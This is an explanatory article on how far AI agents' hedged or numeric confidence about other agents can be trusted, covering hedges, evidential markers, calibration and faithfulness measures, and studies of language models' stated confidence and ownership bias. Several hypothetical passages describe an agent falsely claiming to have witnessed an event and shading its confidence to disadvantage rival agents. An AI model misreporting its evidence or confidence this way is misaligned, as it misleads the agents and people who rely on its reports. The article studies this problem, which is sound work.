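# Whether AI agents' stated confidence about one another can be trusted

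## What a confident claim about another agent says, and how it can be tested

An AI agent is a program that uses a large language model (a system trained to produce text) to plan and carry out a task over many steps, calling software tools, retrieving documents and keeping a memory. Many agents now work with other agents and exchange messages in ordinary language. Some of these messages make claims about a third agent, such as how well it works, whether it followed its instructions, or whether anyone should believe its reports. The wording of a claim usually gives some idea of how sure the sender is. Agents that receive such claims can use them to decide whom to give work to, whose output to check and whom to exclude. Over time the claims add up to a reputation, which is what a group of agents believes about one member and uses to decide how to treat it.

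People face the same difficulty with gossip and job references, and methods for studying it existed before AI agents. Linguists have described how speakers signal doubt and name their sources, and statisticians have developed ways to check forecasts against outcomes. AI research has borrowed from both, though mostly to study models' confidence in their own answers.

Suppose that agent B tells agent A, "C probably altered the test log; I saw the change myself." The claim that C altered the test log is either true or false. "Probably" is a hedge, a word or phrase that weakens the speaker's commitment to the claim. "Definitely" would be a booster, which strengthens that commitment. "I saw the change myself" is an evidential marker, wording that gives the source of the information. These parts vary independently. B could have said "C definitely altered the log, or so I was told", which expresses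 strong commitment but cites a weak source.

### Hedges, boosters and sources

The linguistic study of hedges began with the philosophy of vague categories. Lakoff (1973), in *Hedges*, used the term for "words whose job is to make things fuzzier or less fuzzy". These include "sort of", which fits "a chicken is sort of a bird" but not the same sentence about a robin, and sharpening words such as "very" and "really". A hedge of this kind changes the content of a claim, and the speaker can still be entirely sure of that content. On Lakoff's analysis, if B said "C technically altered the log", B would mean that C's act meets the definition of altering a log but lacks something else that matters, perhaps because C only corrected a timestamp.

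Later work applied the term to the speaker's commitment rather than to the content. *Stance and engagement* (Hyland, 2005), a study of 240 research articles, defines hedges as devices such as "possible", "might" and "perhaps" that show a writer is withholding complete commitment to a proposition. Boosters, such as "clearly" and "obviously", express certainty. This sense of "hedge" is the one that matters for B's "probably", but even in this sense a hedge is not a direct measure of doubt. *Prudence, Precision, and Politeness* (Hyland, 2005) points out that writers may hedge because they lack commitment or because they don't want to express commitment categorically. Some academics hedge to be precise, some to protect their reputations in case they are wrong, and some out of deference to their readers. Boosters can mislead in the other direction, by expressing more certainty than the writer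 has. A sociologist who described building a façade of authority in print told Hyland that "even when I'm uncertain I want to be behind what I say."

How often writers hedge also depends on their discipline and the kind of text they are writing. In a set of 56 articles, Hyland counted 18.5 hedges per thousand words in philosophy and 9.6 in physics. Hedges were almost three times as common in research articles as in textbooks from the same disciplines, because textbook authors mostly present claims as settled. All of this concerns human academics writing about their findings, but it gives reason to expect that how often an agent hedges will depend on the kind of text it takes itself to be writing as well as on what it knows.

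Aikhenvald (2023), in *Speaking about knowledge*, defines evidentiality as the grammatical expression of information source, and reports that linguists have described it for more than a quarter of the world's languages. De Haan's survey chapter in the World Atlas of Language Structures, *Semantic Distinctions of Evidentiality*, gives a higher share, 237 of 418 languages. Of these, 166 mark only indirect evidence and 71 mark both direct and indirect evidence. Linguists disagree about which forms to count, so some gap between the two estimates is expected.

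In some of these languages the marking is obligatory. Tariana, an Arawak language of northern Brazil, has five evidentials, and a Tariana speaker in B's place would have to pick one. The visual form would fit if B watched C edit the file. The inferred form would fit if B found traces of an edit, and the assumed form if B merely reasoned that C must have done it. If another agent told B about it, the reported form would apply. (The remaining form, the nonvisual, covers what one hears, smells or feels.)

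In English and Mandarin, speakers can choose whether to indicate the source of a claim. When they do, they use ordinary words and constructions, a point that Hua, Lin and Hsieh (2026) take from the linguist Wallace Chafe. Their paper, *Do AI Agents Gossip?*, compares talk about absent third parties on a forum for AI agents and on a Taiwanese bulletin board. It sorts the wording into six kinds: direct quotation, reported speech, hearsay, documentary evidence, first-person witness and unmarked.

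Scholars disagree about how much the word "evidential" should cover. In 1986, Chafe used it for a speaker's whole attitude to knowledge, including certainty. Hua and colleagues cite both Aikhenvald and a 1988 survey by Thomas Willett for the narrower sense, the marking of source, although Aikhenvald warns that Willett's approach is flawed. Hyland uses "evidentiality" for a writer's commitment to the reliability of a claim, which Aikhenvald would class as epistemic modality, the expression of certainty or doubt. The narrow sense is more useful for testing what agents tell each other because it separates how sure B is from how B knows.

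Aikhenvald insists that evidentiality, the grammatical marking of how a speaker knows something, has no direct connection with truth or reliability. A speaker can make a true claim and lie only about its source. Suppose agent B tells agent A that agent C altered the log, and adds, "I saw the change myself." If C did alter the log but B only heard about it from agent D, B's claim about C is true but its statement that it saw the change is false. A will then count B as a witness, and if D later repeats the story, A will appear to have two sources when it has only one.

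It is also odd for B to say "probably" about something it claims to have seen. Most likely, B saw the file change and inferred that C was responsible. If so, "I saw" applies only to the change, while "probably" applies to the claim that C made it. A listener who takes "I saw" to cover the whole sentence will give the accusation more weight than B's evidence justifies.

### Three standards that can come apart

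Stated confidence is how sure a speaker claims to be, in numbers or in words. It may or may not match each of three things.

Calibration is agreement with the truth over many claims. Write *c* for the stated confidence and *Y* for the outcome, 1 if the claim is true and 0 if it is false. A speaker is calibrated, in the definition that Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*, use, if

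Pr(*Y* = 1 | *c* = *p*) = *p*

for every level of confidence *p* that the speaker states. Of the claims made at 75%, three quarters should be true. No single claim can be calibrated or uncalibrated, since this is a property of a track record.

Faithfulness is agreement between a model's stated confidence and its internal confidence. Researchers measure internal confidence separately from stated confidence, commonly by sampling the model repeatedly and checking how often it gives the same answer. Evidence match is agreement between stated confidence and the strength of the evidence the model had.

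A confident claim can be calibrated, reflect the agent's conviction, or rest on evidence without doing either of the other two. Suppose agent B says that agent C is definitely to blame and happens to be right. B has read no logs, and across twenty samples it blames C ten times and some other agent ten times. If B keeps making such claims in a setting where the agents it accuses are nearly always guilty, it will be calibrated, because its "definitely" will nearly always be correct, even though it has neither conviction nor evidence.

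Now suppose B misreads a log line recording that C opened the file, and concludes that C changed it. B blames C in nineteen samples out of twenty and reports "almost certainly". That report is faithful to how often B blames C, but the log doesn't justify such confidence. Most claims based on misreadings like this will be false.

The evidence itself can also be misleading. Suppose an intruder has edited several logs under C's name, and B, which is instructed to word its reports according to the log, writes that C is "very likely" responsible. The wording matches the evidence, since any careful reader of the log would say the same, but the accusations are false. If B blames C in only eight of twenty samples, perhaps because its training made it slow to suspect anyone, the report is also unfaithful, because "very likely" overstates how often B itself reaches that conclusion.

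These failures call for different remedies. The guesser's accuracy will drop sharply as soon as B moves to a setting where most of the accused are innocent. The honest misreader needs to read logs better, and being more candid would not help. If the logs were forged, whoever secures them is at fault. The tests also need different materials. Calibration requires outcomes, faithfulness requires repeated access to the model, and evidence match requires a record of the evidence B saw. A researcher who stages the whole episode can have all of these, but Agent A has only one sentence to go on.

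### Scoring a hundred claims

The usual measure of calibration is the expected calibration error. The scorer sorts *N* claims into bins by stated confidence, takes the gap in each bin between the average confidence and the share of claims that proved true, and averages the gaps, weighting each bin *m* by the number of claims *n*ₘ in it:

ECE = Σₘ (*n*ₘ / *N*) × | share trueₘ − average confidenceₘ |

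The Brier score needs no bins. It is the average squared distance between confidence and outcome, so lower is better:

Brier = (1 / *N*) × Σᵢ (*c*ᵢ − *Y*ᵢ)²

Suppose B makes 100 claims about other agents, all with "probably". A reads "probably" as 75%, and 60 of the claims prove true. All the claims fall in one bin, so the expected calibration error is |0.60 − 0.75| = 0.15. For the Brier score, each true claim contributes (0.75 − 1)² = 0.0625 and each false one contributes 0.75² = 0.5625, so the average is 0.6 × 0.0625 + 0.4 × 0.5625 = 0.2625. B's claims, as A reads them, score slightly worse than saying "50%" every time, which would score 0.25.

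B could reduce its expected calibration error to zero by saying "60%" every time. This would not help A decide which agent to investigate, because B would give the same figure for every agent. Lin and colleagues make the general point that a constant forecast at the average rate is perfectly calibrated but uninformative.

The constant speaker lacks discrimination, the degree to which confidence separates true claims from false ones, regardless of its average level. The usual measure is the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the chance that a randomly chosen true claim carries higher confidence than a randomly chosen false one, with ties counting half. An AUROC of 0.5 means no separation, and 1 means perfect separation. Four imaginary speakers making the same 100 claims show how the measures differ.

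| Speaker | Stated confidence | Expected calibration error | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B, with A's reading of "probably" | 75% for all 100 (60 true) | 0.15 | 0.263 | 0.50 |
| States the average rate | 60% for all 100 | 0 | 0.240 | 0.50 |
| Sorts the claims | 90% for 50 (45 true), 30% for 50 (15 true) | 0 | 0.150 | 0.81 |
| Sorts the claims but overstates | 99% for the same 50, 60% for the rest | 0.195 | 0.199 | 0.81 |

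The last speaker has the worst calibration of the four but is still more useful than the one that always states the average, because it gives higher figures to the claims that are more likely to be true. A listener who learns that its 99% claims are right 90% of the time and its 60% claims are right 30% of the time can correct for the exaggeration. No such correction would make the constant speaker more useful, because it gives every claim the same figure.

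The Brier score reflects both qualities because it equals a penalty for miscalibration, minus a credit for separating cases, plus a term fixed by the average rate. For B that is 0.0225 − 0 + 0.24, and for the speaker who sorts well it is 0 − 0.09 + 0.24. It is also a proper scoring rule, meaning that an agent gets the best expected score by reporting the probability it actually believes. This matters once agents' rewards depend on their reports. The expected calibration error is a cruder measure. Lin and colleagues note that its value depends on how many bins the scorer uses and where their edges fall, and that these choices can reverse the ranking of competing methods.

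### Whose "probably"?

B said only "probably," and A read that as 75%. The verdict of overconfidence depends on that reading. If A had read "probably" as 60%, the same hundred claims would have been perfectly calibrated.

People vary widely in what probability they mean by words like "possible". *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (Ulmer, Lorson and colleagues, 2025) reviews studies in which people used and understood "possible" to mean anything from 17% to 89%, with an average of 42%. If a speaker's "possible" claims come true 42% of the time, a listener who takes the word to mean 17% would find the speaker underconfident by 25 percentage points, while one who takes it to mean 89% would find the same speaker overconfident by 47.

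People also take the same expression to mean a higher likelihood when the event is more common and, among equally common events, when the consequences are more severe. For example, they take "possible" to mean a higher likelihood for deafness than for insomnia. Listening agents may have learned the same habit, though this is a conjecture from human data. If so, they would read "C possibly leaked the password" as a stronger accusation than "C possibly misnamed a file", and hedging would protect C least from the most serious accusations.

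Scoring words therefore requires a mapping from words to numbers, and what the score measures depends on the mapping. If the mapping uses the probabilities A reads into B's words, the score measures how far those words would mislead A. If it uses the probabilities B normally attaches to them, the score measures whether B's judgements are sound, though A may still misunderstand every one of them. Researchers often use average ratings from human studies or a scale of their own, which may not match how either A or B understands the words. They can also fit the mapping to B's record, setting "probably" at 60% because 60 of the 100 claims B made with that word were true. B is then calibrated on those claims by construction, so only new claims can test its calibration.

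A mapping fitted in one setting may also be wrong in another. Ulmer and colleagues asked six commercial models the same 250 trivia questions in different roles, such as an employee trying to impress a boss or a suspect under interrogation. Whether the models expressed confidence in words or numbers varied with the role, and so did their calibration. The study measured the models' confidence in their own answers, and the models, which included GPT-4o mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku, are far behind current ones. Still, a mapping for "probably" fitted while B was answering questions should be tested again before it is trusted when B is denouncing a colleague.

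Discrimination is less affected by this, because measuring it requires only a ranking. If "definitely" ranks above "probably" and "probably" above "possibly", the AUROC can be calculated without any percentages. When claims are divided only into boosted and hedged, Ulmer and colleagues use Yule's Y, which is 1 when every boosted claim is true and every hedged one false, and −1 in the opposite case. The speaker in the table who sorts the claims well would score about 0.64 by saying "definitely" instead of 90% and "possibly" instead of 30%.

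Asking for confidence as a number avoids having to convert words to numbers, and 61% of the methods in the Ulmer survey of 53 publications do this. Numbers are also imprecise, however, because people round to multiples of five and listeners know it. Agents talking to one another in ordinary language will still often express confidence in words.

### When the claim is about somebody else

The formulas are the same whomever a claim concerns, but their inputs are hard to obtain, starting with the claims themselves. A claim such as "C is careless" can't be checked until someone decides what counts as careless, whereas "C altered the test log" has a definite answer. Identifying the relevant statements also takes judgement. Two human annotators for Hua and colleagues agreed only moderately on which forum posts contained evaluative talk about an absent third party, with a score of 0.53 on a scale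 where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

No wording can remove the limits on a speaker's evidence about another agent. Tariana speakers report their own nausea with the nonvisual evidential and a stranger's with the visual or the inferred one because, as one speaker explained to Aikhenvald, "one cannot feel what others feel". B may have seen C change the file but cannot have seen that C meant to deceive anyone, so a claim that C is dishonest always contains an inference, however it is marked. A usually sees neither the file nor the inference. Lin and colleagues write that an agent that accepts another's confident claim inherits the uncertainty behind it, often without knowing where that uncertainty came from. Asking a further agent may not help, since agents with a shared training history can agree because they make the same mistakes.

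Testing a claim also requires finding out whether it was true. An accusation, unlike a trivia answer, may never be confirmed or refuted, particularly if A simply stops working with C and nobody investigates. Lin and colleagues list missing correctness labels among the main obstacles to scoring agents even on the steps of their own work. Checking only some of the claims can mislead. Suppose someone investigates 40 of B's 100 "probably" claims and finds 30 of them true. That is 75%, exactly the rate A takes "probably" to mean. But with the other 60 unexamined, the true share for the whole set could be anything from 30% to 90%. The checked claims are also unlikely to be a random sample, since people tend to investigate the accusations that already look serious.

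B may also gain from being believed. In the account of human communication that Ulmer and colleagues draw on, a listener wants true and relevant information, while a speaker may choose whatever message will have the desired effect, overstating or understating confidence as needed. B often has little to gain from doing this on a trivia question, but much more if it competes with C for work. The usual scores can fail to detect it. Suppose A has learned to read B's "probably" as 60%, and 60 of the 100 claims B labels this way are true, so the expected calibration error is zero. Fifty of the claims accuse B's rivals, and 20 of those are true. The other fifty accuse agents that aren't B's rivals, and 40 of those are true. B is overstating its case against rivals by 20 points and understating its case against the others by the same amount, but only scoring the two groups separately reveals this.

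## Whether a model's hedges and percentages match its own confidence

An agent that competes for work may overstate what it knows about a rival. Detecting this requires knowing how well the agent's wording reflects its confidence when it has nothing to gain. Researchers have studied this mainly with quiz questions. A model answers and adds a hedge or a percentage, which they compare with a separate measure of how sure it was or with whether the answer was correct. None of the studies below asked a model to judge another agent, so their results cover only models' confidence in their own answers.

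### Measuring internal confidence by asking again

To estimate internal confidence by resampling, Liu and Cohan (2026), in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, draw *K* = 20 new responses to the same question. For each sentence *s* of the model's original response, a second model gives each new response a score *x*, which is 0 if the response agrees with the sentence, 1 if it contradicts it and 0.5 if it doesn't bear on it. Internal confidence is then

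conf(*s*) = 1 − (1 / *K*) × Σₖ *x*ₖ

Suppose agent B writes that agent C probably altered the test log, and a researcher runs B twenty more times on the same evidence. B blames C in thirteen runs, blames D instead in four, and reaches no view in three. A run with no view counts as half a contradiction, so B's internal confidence is 1 − (4 + 3 × 0.5) / 20 = 0.725. That is close to 70%, the median probability that people attached to "probably" in a survey that Liu and Cohan use, so B's wording would be faithful.

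A high consistency score shows only that the model keeps giving the same answer, which may be wrong every time. *Too Consistent to Detect* (Tan et al., 2025) defines an error as self-consistent when the model's default answer is wrong and fifteen sampled responses all mean the same as that answer. Detectors that look for disagreement among samples fail on such errors. One had an AUROC of 0.88 on other errors but 0.46 on self-consistent ones, slightly worse than chance, according to the summary in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (Althoubi, 2026). Althoubi also cites a finding that GPT-4.1 was wrong 48% of the time on hard science questions where more than 80% of its samples agreed. That figure is rough because it comes from runs that students submitted for a course without recording the exact model version.

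Written reasoning makes this problem worse in one respect. Althoubi tested two Qwen3 models that can answer with or without a chain of reasoning, so everything else about each model stayed fixed. The study sampled eight answers per problem on five benchmarks and measured the chance that two wrong answers to the same problem match. Reasoning raised that chance in all ten comparisons, by a median of 13 percentage points, so asking again is less likely to expose a reasoning model's mistakes. Reasoning also made mistakes less common, and the share of problems on which fewer than half the samples were correct fell from 37% to 14%.

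Resampling can still measure what a model is inclined to say, but it is a mistake to treat the model's consistency as evidence that it is right.

The main alternative to resampling is the probability that the model assigns to the words of its answer. Outsiders often cannot see this probability, and a high one does not always indicate a correct answer. In the smaller of Althoubi's two Qwen3 models, a high probability predicted correct answers when reasoning was off and wrong answers when it was on. A faithfulness score therefore depends partly on which measure of internal confidence the researcher chose.

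There is better evidence that a model has an internal measure of confidence to report. Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026), in *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, traced how Google's Gemma 3 27B arrives at a stated confidence on trivia questions. They found that a representation of confidence forms just after the answer and that the model later retrieves it to state how sure it is. When they copied this representation from a low-confidence trial into a high-confidence one, stated confidence dropped, although the question and answer stayed the same. The representation also explained much of the variation in stated confidence that answer probabilities did not. Stated confidence tracked correctness moderately well, with an expected calibration error of 0.12 and an AUROC of 0.71.

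### What "probably" means to the model that writes it

In the standard test of faithfulness, a judge model rates how decisive each sentence would sound to a person, from 0 to 1. The score is 1 minus the gap between that rating and the tested model's internal confidence. The final score gives equal weight to every level of internal confidence, because otherwise a model that is nearly always sure could score well by never hedging. Yona, Geva and Matias (2026), in *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward*, report that the best current models typically score between 0.5 and 0.7. These scores are poor, since by the same formula a model that always sounded completely certain would score 0.5, and one that always sounded half sure would score 0.75.

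The test may be unfair to models, however. A model could use "perhaps" differently from people and still use it consistently, in which case a listener could learn its private vocabulary. Liu and Cohan set out to test this possibility. They define the marker internal confidence (MIC) of an expression *E* as the average internal confidence of the sentences in which a model uses it on a given dataset:

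MIC(*E*) = (1 / *S*) × Σ conf(*s*), summed over the *S* sentences *s* that contain *E*

If B writes "probably" in three sentences with internal confidences of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.5, the word has an MIC of 0.7 for B on that task. That value needs to hold the next time B uses the word, even if people wouldn't read "probably" as 70%.

Liu and Cohan calculated these values for 13 models on 11 datasets, which ranged from obscure facts about films and authors to school science. They told the models to hedge when uncertain, using at most one marker per sentence, and counted the absence of a hedge as a separate marker. They turned reasoning off, or set it to the minimum where that wasn't possible. The results for three of the models show the main patterns.

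| Measure | GPT-5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average error when a marker's value comes from the same task | 0.11 | 0.08 | 0.11 |
| Average error when it comes from another task | 0.26 | 0.12 | 0.13 |
| Spread of one marker's values across tasks | 0.18 | 0.11 | 0.16 |
| Spread of different markers' values within a task | 0.16 | 0.08 | 0.17 |
| Agreement between tasks on how markers rank | 0.83 | 0.32 | 0.88 |
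| The same, leaving out unhedged sentences | 0.33 | 0.12 | 0.27 |
| Correlation of markers' values with accuracy across tasks | 0.63 | 0.07 | 0.66 |

Within a task, a given hedge or percentage corresponds to a fairly stable level of internal confidence for each model. A value learned from one set of questions predicts the model's internal confidence on new questions of the same kind to within about 0.1. When the value comes from another task, the error grows for every model and more than doubles for GPT-5.

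The two rows on spread give the standard deviation of the values divided by their mean. For GPT-5 and Qwen3-32B, the two figures are nearly equal, so changing the task changes what a marker means about as much as changing the marker does. The values are close together even though the models' internal confidence usually ranged from 0 to 1. Of the three models, Gemini 3.1 Pro has markers that vary least across tasks, but they also differ least from one another, so their consistency is of limited use.

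The ranking results look better, mostly because they include the difference between hedging and not hedging. GPT-5's markers keep much the same order from one dataset to the next, with a rank correlation of 0.83, where 1 is an identical order and 0 is no relation. When Liu and Cohan removed the unhedged sentences, the correlation fell for 11 of the 13 models, and for Gemini 3 Flash it fell from 0.76 to 0.03. It rose from 0.68 to 0.80 for Llama 3.3 70B and hardly changed for the small Qwen3-1.7B. For most models, a listener learns something from whether a sentence contains a hedge and much less from which hedge it is.

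Suppose agent A has learned what Qwen3-32B means by "probably" from its answers to school science questions, where the word corresponds to an internal confidence of 0.96. On SimpleQA, a set of deliberately difficult factual questions, "probably" corresponds to 0.58. If A assumes the word means the same thing on both, it will overestimate the model's internal confidence on SimpleQA by 38 percentage points. Even "possibly" on the science questions, at 0.86, indicates more confidence than "probably" on SimpleQA. The order of hedges can also change. "Presumably" ranks above "probably" on the science questions (0.99 against 0.96) but below it on obscure facts about people and films (0.59 against 0.66).

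Judging whether a colleague altered a log is a different kind of task, and nobody has measured how much confidence "probably" reflects there. The drift does follow a pattern, though. For most models, the same marker reflects higher internal confidence on datasets where the model is more accurate, as the last row of the table shows for GPT-5 and Qwen3-32B. "Probably" seems to mean something like "fairly sure, for this kind of question". A listener could correct for that if it knew how hard the speaker finds that kind of question, but an agent that hears a single accusation rarely knows how hard the case was to judge.

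Some of the instability may come from the measurement. In one example that Liu and Cohan print, GPT-5 writes that colder oceans are "often" more hostile to algae, and the method counts "often" as a marker of confidence. The word is a hedge in Lakoff's older sense, since it limits the claim about oceans without indicating how sure the model is. Mixing such words with "probably" will blur the values. However, the results hold when Liu and Cohan keep only markers that appear at least 100 times. Telling the model that it has excellent self-awareness did not help. The drift between tasks stayed roughly the same, and the values of different markers moved closer together.

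A larger gap in the evidence concerns models that reason at length before they answer, as most current agents do. *Quantifying Faithful Confidence Expression in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) notes that earlier work has concentrated on models that don't reason, on confidence in the final answer, or on agreement with the facts. How well a hedge matches the model's confidence may differ between the middle of a long chain of reasoning and a short reply.

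### When the question is accuracy

A listener usually cares more about whether a claim is true than about what the speaker believes. Liu, Zong and colleagues (2025) had already compared models' hedges with the accuracy of their answers in *Revisiting Epistemic Markers in Confidence Estimation*. They define a marker's confidence as the share of answers containing it that are correct. If a model says "fairly certain" in 50 answers and 40 are right, the marker's confidence is 80% on that dataset.

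The two definitions differ much as faithfulness and calibration do, and they give different results whenever a model is consistently wrong. If B gives the same wrong answer in every sample and always adds "definitely", the word has a marker internal confidence of 1 and an accuracy of 0. A developer checking whether B misreports its own state needs the internal confidence, while agent A needs the accuracy to decide whether to exclude C from a project.

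The results were nevertheless similar. Across seven models and seven datasets, a marker's accuracy on training questions predicted its accuracy on new questions from the same dataset with an average calibration error of 8.2%. On other datasets the error rose to 17.7%. The markers' order was also unstable, with an average rank correlation of 0.21. More capable models did better on both measures, but the best rank correlation, for Qwen2.5-32B, was only 0.37. These models, including GPT-4o, are now old. The newer models Liu and Cohan tested show the same weakness when unhedged sentences are left out, so it has probably not disappeared, although the two studies measure different things.

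Liu and colleagues also asked the models for percentages, which had an average calibration error of 16.6%. Words therefore did better than percentages on familiar tasks and slightly worse on unfamiliar ones. The method gave words an advantage, because the researchers fitted each marker's value to the model's own record but used its percentages unadjusted. Even so, GPT-4o's percentages had an error of only 7.6%, compared with 8.6% for its words on familiar tasks.

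### Words and percentages

Earlier research usually started with percentages. In 2022, Stephanie Lin, Jacob Hilton and Owain Evans trained a model to state calibrated percentages. A year later, Katherine Tian and colleagues found that, in models trained on human feedback, stated confidence could be better calibrated than the probabilities the models assigned to their answers. Miao Xiong and colleagues then found that stated confidence was often too high, though less so in more capable models. In 2024, Gal Yona, Roee Aharoni and Mor Geva introduced the test that compares a model's decisiveness with its internal confidence, and used it to show that models could not faithfully put their uncertainty into words.

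*Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs* (Terranova, Birch and Ross, 2026) is the broadest recent comparison, covering English, French, German, Italian, Hindi, Japanese and Mandarin. To find out how people read hedges, the researchers had GPT-5 mini write answers at four levels of confidence and recruited ten native speakers per language to rate 80 of them. Each rater gave the lowest and highest probability that the wording seemed to convey. After dropping unreliable raters, the researchers fitted a probability distribution to each expression, so that "possibly" stood for a range instead of a single number.

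They then put 1,000 multiple-choice questions per language to 23 open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters, and compared four signals of confidence:

- the probability that the model assigned to its chosen option;
- the share of ten samples that agreed;
- a hedge, converted to a probability using the human ratings;
- a percentage that the model stated.

Option probabilities were the best calibrated, followed by agreement among samples, then hedges, and finally stated percentages. Some models stated less than 25% confidence in the option they had chosen out of four, which makes little sense because a blind guess would be right 25% of the time. Asking for a hedge also seemed to make the option probabilities less well calibrated. Their calibration error averaged 0.11 when the model gave only its answer and 0.28 when it had to add a hedge in the style of some examples.

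The order changed when five mid-sized models had to answer without options to choose from, which is closer to how agents write to each other. Hedges had a lower calibration error (0.490) than answer probabilities (0.537), but both errors are very large. The AUROC was about 0.56 for hedges and 0.55 for probabilities, so neither separated right answers from wrong ones much better than chance.

English had the best calibration of the seven languages, and its lead was statistically significant over all but French. Differences in accuracy explained only part of the gap. Human raters also read the expressions differently across languages, placing the Italian ones at about 58% on average, the English at 50% and the Japanese at 47%, although the instructions specified the same levels of confidence in each language. Some of this may reflect how GPT-5 mini phrases things in Italian or Japanese. Either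 way, a listener who applies a table of English hedges to a Japanese message will misjudge the confidence it expresses.

Larger models do much better with percentages than this ranking suggests. In *ConfidenceBench*, ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026) put 200 unpublished multiple-choice questions to 15 commercial models and asked for a percentage with each answer. The questions covered physical situations, precise arithmetic, particular words in famous books, and facts that nobody could know without having been there, such as the colour of a kiosk in Madrid on a given day. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro had the best Brier scores, at 0.103 each (lower is better). A guesser who said 25% every time would score 0.1875. Claude's percentages were somewhat too low on all four kinds of question, so a listener who discounts every AI model's confidence would have made them less accurate.

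The one human tester, who had a minute per question and access to the internet, scored 0.105, about the same as Gemini. But the Brier score also rewards getting more answers right, and Gemini was correct on 82.7% of the questions, compared with 70.5% for the tester. If each had stated their own accuracy as their confidence on every question, Gemini would have scored about 0.143 and the tester 0.208. Gemini's actual score was better than this by about 0.04, and the tester's by about 0.10. The tester was therefore considerably better at telling good answers from bad ones, though a single volunteer is weak evidence for any general comparison with people.

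Five of the 15 models did worse than the guesser, and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, one of the newest models in the test, was the worst at 0.367. Within a generation, larger models scored better than smaller ones. GPT-5 improved from 0.141 at low reasoning effort to 0.117 at the standard setting, and scored 0.121 at high effort. Some of that improvement may come from answering more questions correctly rather than from judging the answers better.

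For agents built on strong models, a percentage is probably better than a hedge when a listener can ask for one. The listener doesn't have to work out what number a word like "probably" stands for, and several models now give percentages that are useful without adjustment. The choice matters less with small open models, because both their hedges and their percentages are unreliable. For both kinds of model, the good results come from multiple-choice questions that explicitly ask for a probability, whereas an agent that volunteers "C is probably careless" in the middle of a project hasn't been asked for one.

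### Why stated confidence runs too high

One explanation is that models copy how people write. Ulmer and colleagues counted expressions of confidence in several collections of text and found that "100 percent" is especially common in newspaper articles, which quote people as being absolutely sure, while 50 is more common in books and on Reddit than in scientific papers. The frequency of words such as "probably" also depends on the kind of text. Expressions that are common in these collections tend to be common in models' answers too, with rank correlations between 0.33 and 0.53. This is suggestive, but nobody outside the companies knows whether the models trained on these texts. Imitation would help explain why models favour multiples of five and why the same word means different things in different domains. It doesn't by itself explain why the errors lean towards overconfidence.

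Later stages of training may add that lean toward confident wording. Ulmer and colleagues found more boosters than hedges in three of four datasets used to teach models to follow instructions, although many of the expressions were ambiguous. Developers often then train the model to produce answers that score highly with a reward model, a system that predicts which answers people will prefer. Ulmer and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Kaitlyn Zhou and colleagues in which reward models gave plain statements higher scores than boosted ones and gave hedged statements negative scores. A model trained to raise such scores learns to leave out hedges, even when its internal confidence is low.

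However, this can't be the whole explanation. Terranova and colleagues compared models before and after instruction training and found that it generally made hedges and percentages better calibrated, but made option probabilities and agreement among samples worse calibrated. They attribute the improvement to the models' greater ability to follow instructions and produce the requested format. Training can thus make a model better at reporting its confidence while also distorting that confidence.

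Another proposal, from the developers of a method called ADVICE, is that models are overconfident partly because they take too little account of the answer they have just given (cited in *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models*, 2026). If so, a model would state much the same confidence after a good answer as after a bad one. Kumaran and colleagues' experiments suggest that the problem is not general. When they erased the content of Gemma's high-confidence answers from its internal processing, its stated confidence fell to the lowest level, so that confidence had depended on the answers.

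The inflation may also come from specific parts of the model. In *Wired for Overconfidence*, Zhao, He and colleagues (2026) examined cases where two small models, Qwen2.5-3B and Llama 3.2 3B, were confidently wrong. They replaced the wrong answer in each reply with the correct one and kept the cases where stated confidence then fell sharply, meaning that the model had been surer of its mistake than of the correct answer. By comparing the two versions, they found a small group of components, mostly in the middle and later layers, that pushed stated confidence up. Adjusting the ten most important components while the model stated its confidence cut Qwen's calibration error on obscure facts from 0.492 to 0.111, without changing any answers.

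However, lower calibration error was not always an improvement. In the Llama model, a slightly stronger adjustment reduced the error further, from 0.063 to 0.020, but worsened the Brier score from 0.146 to 0.161. Since the answers were the same, the model had probably begun to give similar figures for right and wrong answers, making its confidence less useful for telling them apart.

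## Whether models judge others better than they judge themselves

The overconfidence described so far concerns answers that a model has just given. A model may inflate its confidence less when judging work that isn't its own, but it may also be less accurate because it can't see how the work was done. Experiments with quiz answers find less inflation. However, in games where agents must guess each other's hidden roles, some models are wrong far more often than their confidence implies.

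### One answer, two apparent authors

In *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026) kept the answer fixed and changed who appeared to have given it. They took multiple-choice questions from 57 subjects and showed each model all four options, one at a time. In one version, the option appeared as the model's own earlier reply, and the researchers asked the model how confident it was in "your answer". In the other, the option appeared in the user's message, and they asked about "the answer".

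The six open-weight models had between 4 and 70 billion parameters and came from the Llama 3.1, Qwen3 and Gemma 3 families. The researchers measured confidence in three ways: the probability the model assigned to calling the answer true, a percentage it stated, and its choice among seven phrases from "very low" to "very high", which were converted to evenly spaced values between 0 and 1.

| Way of asking | Extra confidence when the answer appears to be the model's own | Calibration error, own answer | Calibration error, user's answer |
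|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of "true" | 15.8 points | 0.288 | 0.190 |
| Stated percentage | 18.1 points | 0.608 | 0.429 |
| Seven phrases | 26.8 points | 0.501 | 0.240 |

The researchers call this ownership bias. Sycophancy, the tendency of models to agree with users, would have had the opposite effect, raising confidence in the user's answers. The bias was largest on the verbal scale, where it was 46 points for Qwen3 30B but 2.5 for Llama 3.1 70B. For GPT-5.2, it was 22 points with phrases and 11 with percentages. On a set of mathematics problems, however, the bias was not largest on the verbal scale.

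Models also overrated the user's answers. Only one option in four is correct, so confidence across the four should add up to 100%. When the answers appeared to be the model's own, the average total was between 198% and 315%, depending on how the question was asked. When they appeared to be the user's, it was still between 135% and 243%. With ratings this inflated, lowering all of them equally would usually improve the calibration error, so the improvement doesn't show that models were better at telling correct answers from incorrect ones.

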